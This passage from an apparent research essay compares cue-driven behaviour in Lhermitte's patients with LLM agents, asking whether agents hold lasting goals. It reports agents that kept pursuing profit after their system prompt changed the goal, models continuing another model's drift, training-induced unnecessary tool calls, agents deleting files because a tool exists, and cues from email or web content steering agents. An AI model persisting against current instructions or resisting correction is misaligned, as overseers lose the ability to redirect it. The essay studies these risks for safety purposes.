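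The idea of a maintained goal is also harder to apply to an agent whose system prompt stays in view throughout the task. The agent may follow the prompt at every step without holding any goal that would persist if the prompt were removed. Menon and colleagues came close to testing this when they edited the system prompt after 15 rounds to change the goal from profit to emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models switched immediately.

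The agents that failed to switch kept pursuing a goal that no current instruction supported. They may have had a lasting aim, or they may just have continued the pattern in their context, which still held 15 rounds of their own profit-seeking. Deleting that record would show which explanation is right. If the agent then adopted the new goal, the old goal had lasted only because the agent could see its earlier actions.

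Some tendencies do not depend on the context, because training has stored them in the model. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded models only for correct final answers, the number of tool calls rose by about 65 percent during training. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7 percent in a smaller model and 60.7 percent in a larger one, without any loss of accuracy. An unnecessary tool call can therefore reflect a habit that training rewarded, as well as a response to the tool's presence in the context.

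Patients also have lasting habits, but they formed them over years of using the objects for their own purposes. A developer can unintentionally give a model a new habit, and every copy of the model will have it.

Inactivity was a symptom in Lhermitte's patients, because healthy people start activities on their own. It is normal in a language model, which usually produces nothing until software gives it some input. Leaving a model without a prompt therefore doesn't test whether it has goals. Developers could instead let an agent run repeatedly with tools but no task, though they should expect it to respond to the presence of the tools and the empty request.

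### What follows for goals and safety

One argument about the risks of AI is that capable systems will have goals of their own, because difficult tasks require goals. The argument from preserved skill weakens this inference for short, familiar actions, which a system could perform well without a lasting goal.

The argument is stronger for tasks that take weeks. Something has to connect the steps and return the agent to the task when a step fails. This might be a goal represented inside the model, a list it keeps in its files or a test that keeps reporting errors. Any of these can produce goal-directed behavior, and the people affected by that behavior may not care which one produced it.

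An agent can pursue a goal for weeks without the goal being its own, just as an employee can work for a year on a project the company chose. To show that an agent has a goal of its own, researchers would need to find an aim that nobody assigned and that persists across different prompts, tools and records of past behavior. Arike and colleagues did not look for such an aim, since they tested only goals given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well agents pursued the goal they were given.

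The patients therefore give no reason to think that capable AI systems will lack goals. A patient's frontal damage is fixed, apart from natural recovery, whereas developers train agents to persist because customers want tasks finished. This training may make agents persist in pursuing any objective the context supplies. It could also give them a lasting preference for things that often earned rewards, such as high scores. Evidence from tool use shows that training can create a lasting tendency, but a tendency to call tools is much simpler than a goal that guides a plan.

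A system that only responded to cues could still be dangerous, because one action can do serious harm. The woman with the syringe in Lhermitte's office needed no long-term plan. Her skill would have made the injection more likely to succeed without making it more appropriate. An agent that deletes files because a deletion tool is available raises the same problem.

Whoever controls the cues can also influence a system that depends on them. When an agent reads email or browses the web, many people besides the user can supply those cues. Other agents can too, as Menon and colleagues found when newer models continued an older model's drift. If the context leads an agent to take on the role of a determined attacker, it may keep the attacker's aim only until the conversation ends, which can be days later.

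Greater persistence would not necessarily solve these problems. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction. The agents that best ignore a misleading email could be the hardest to redirect when their original instructions were wrong. Developers should therefore test whether an agent will abandon a task when a person with authority tells it to, while the tempting tool is still available and work remains. They should keep observing the agent for some time after it stops, since some of the patients who stopped imitating the examiner soon began again.
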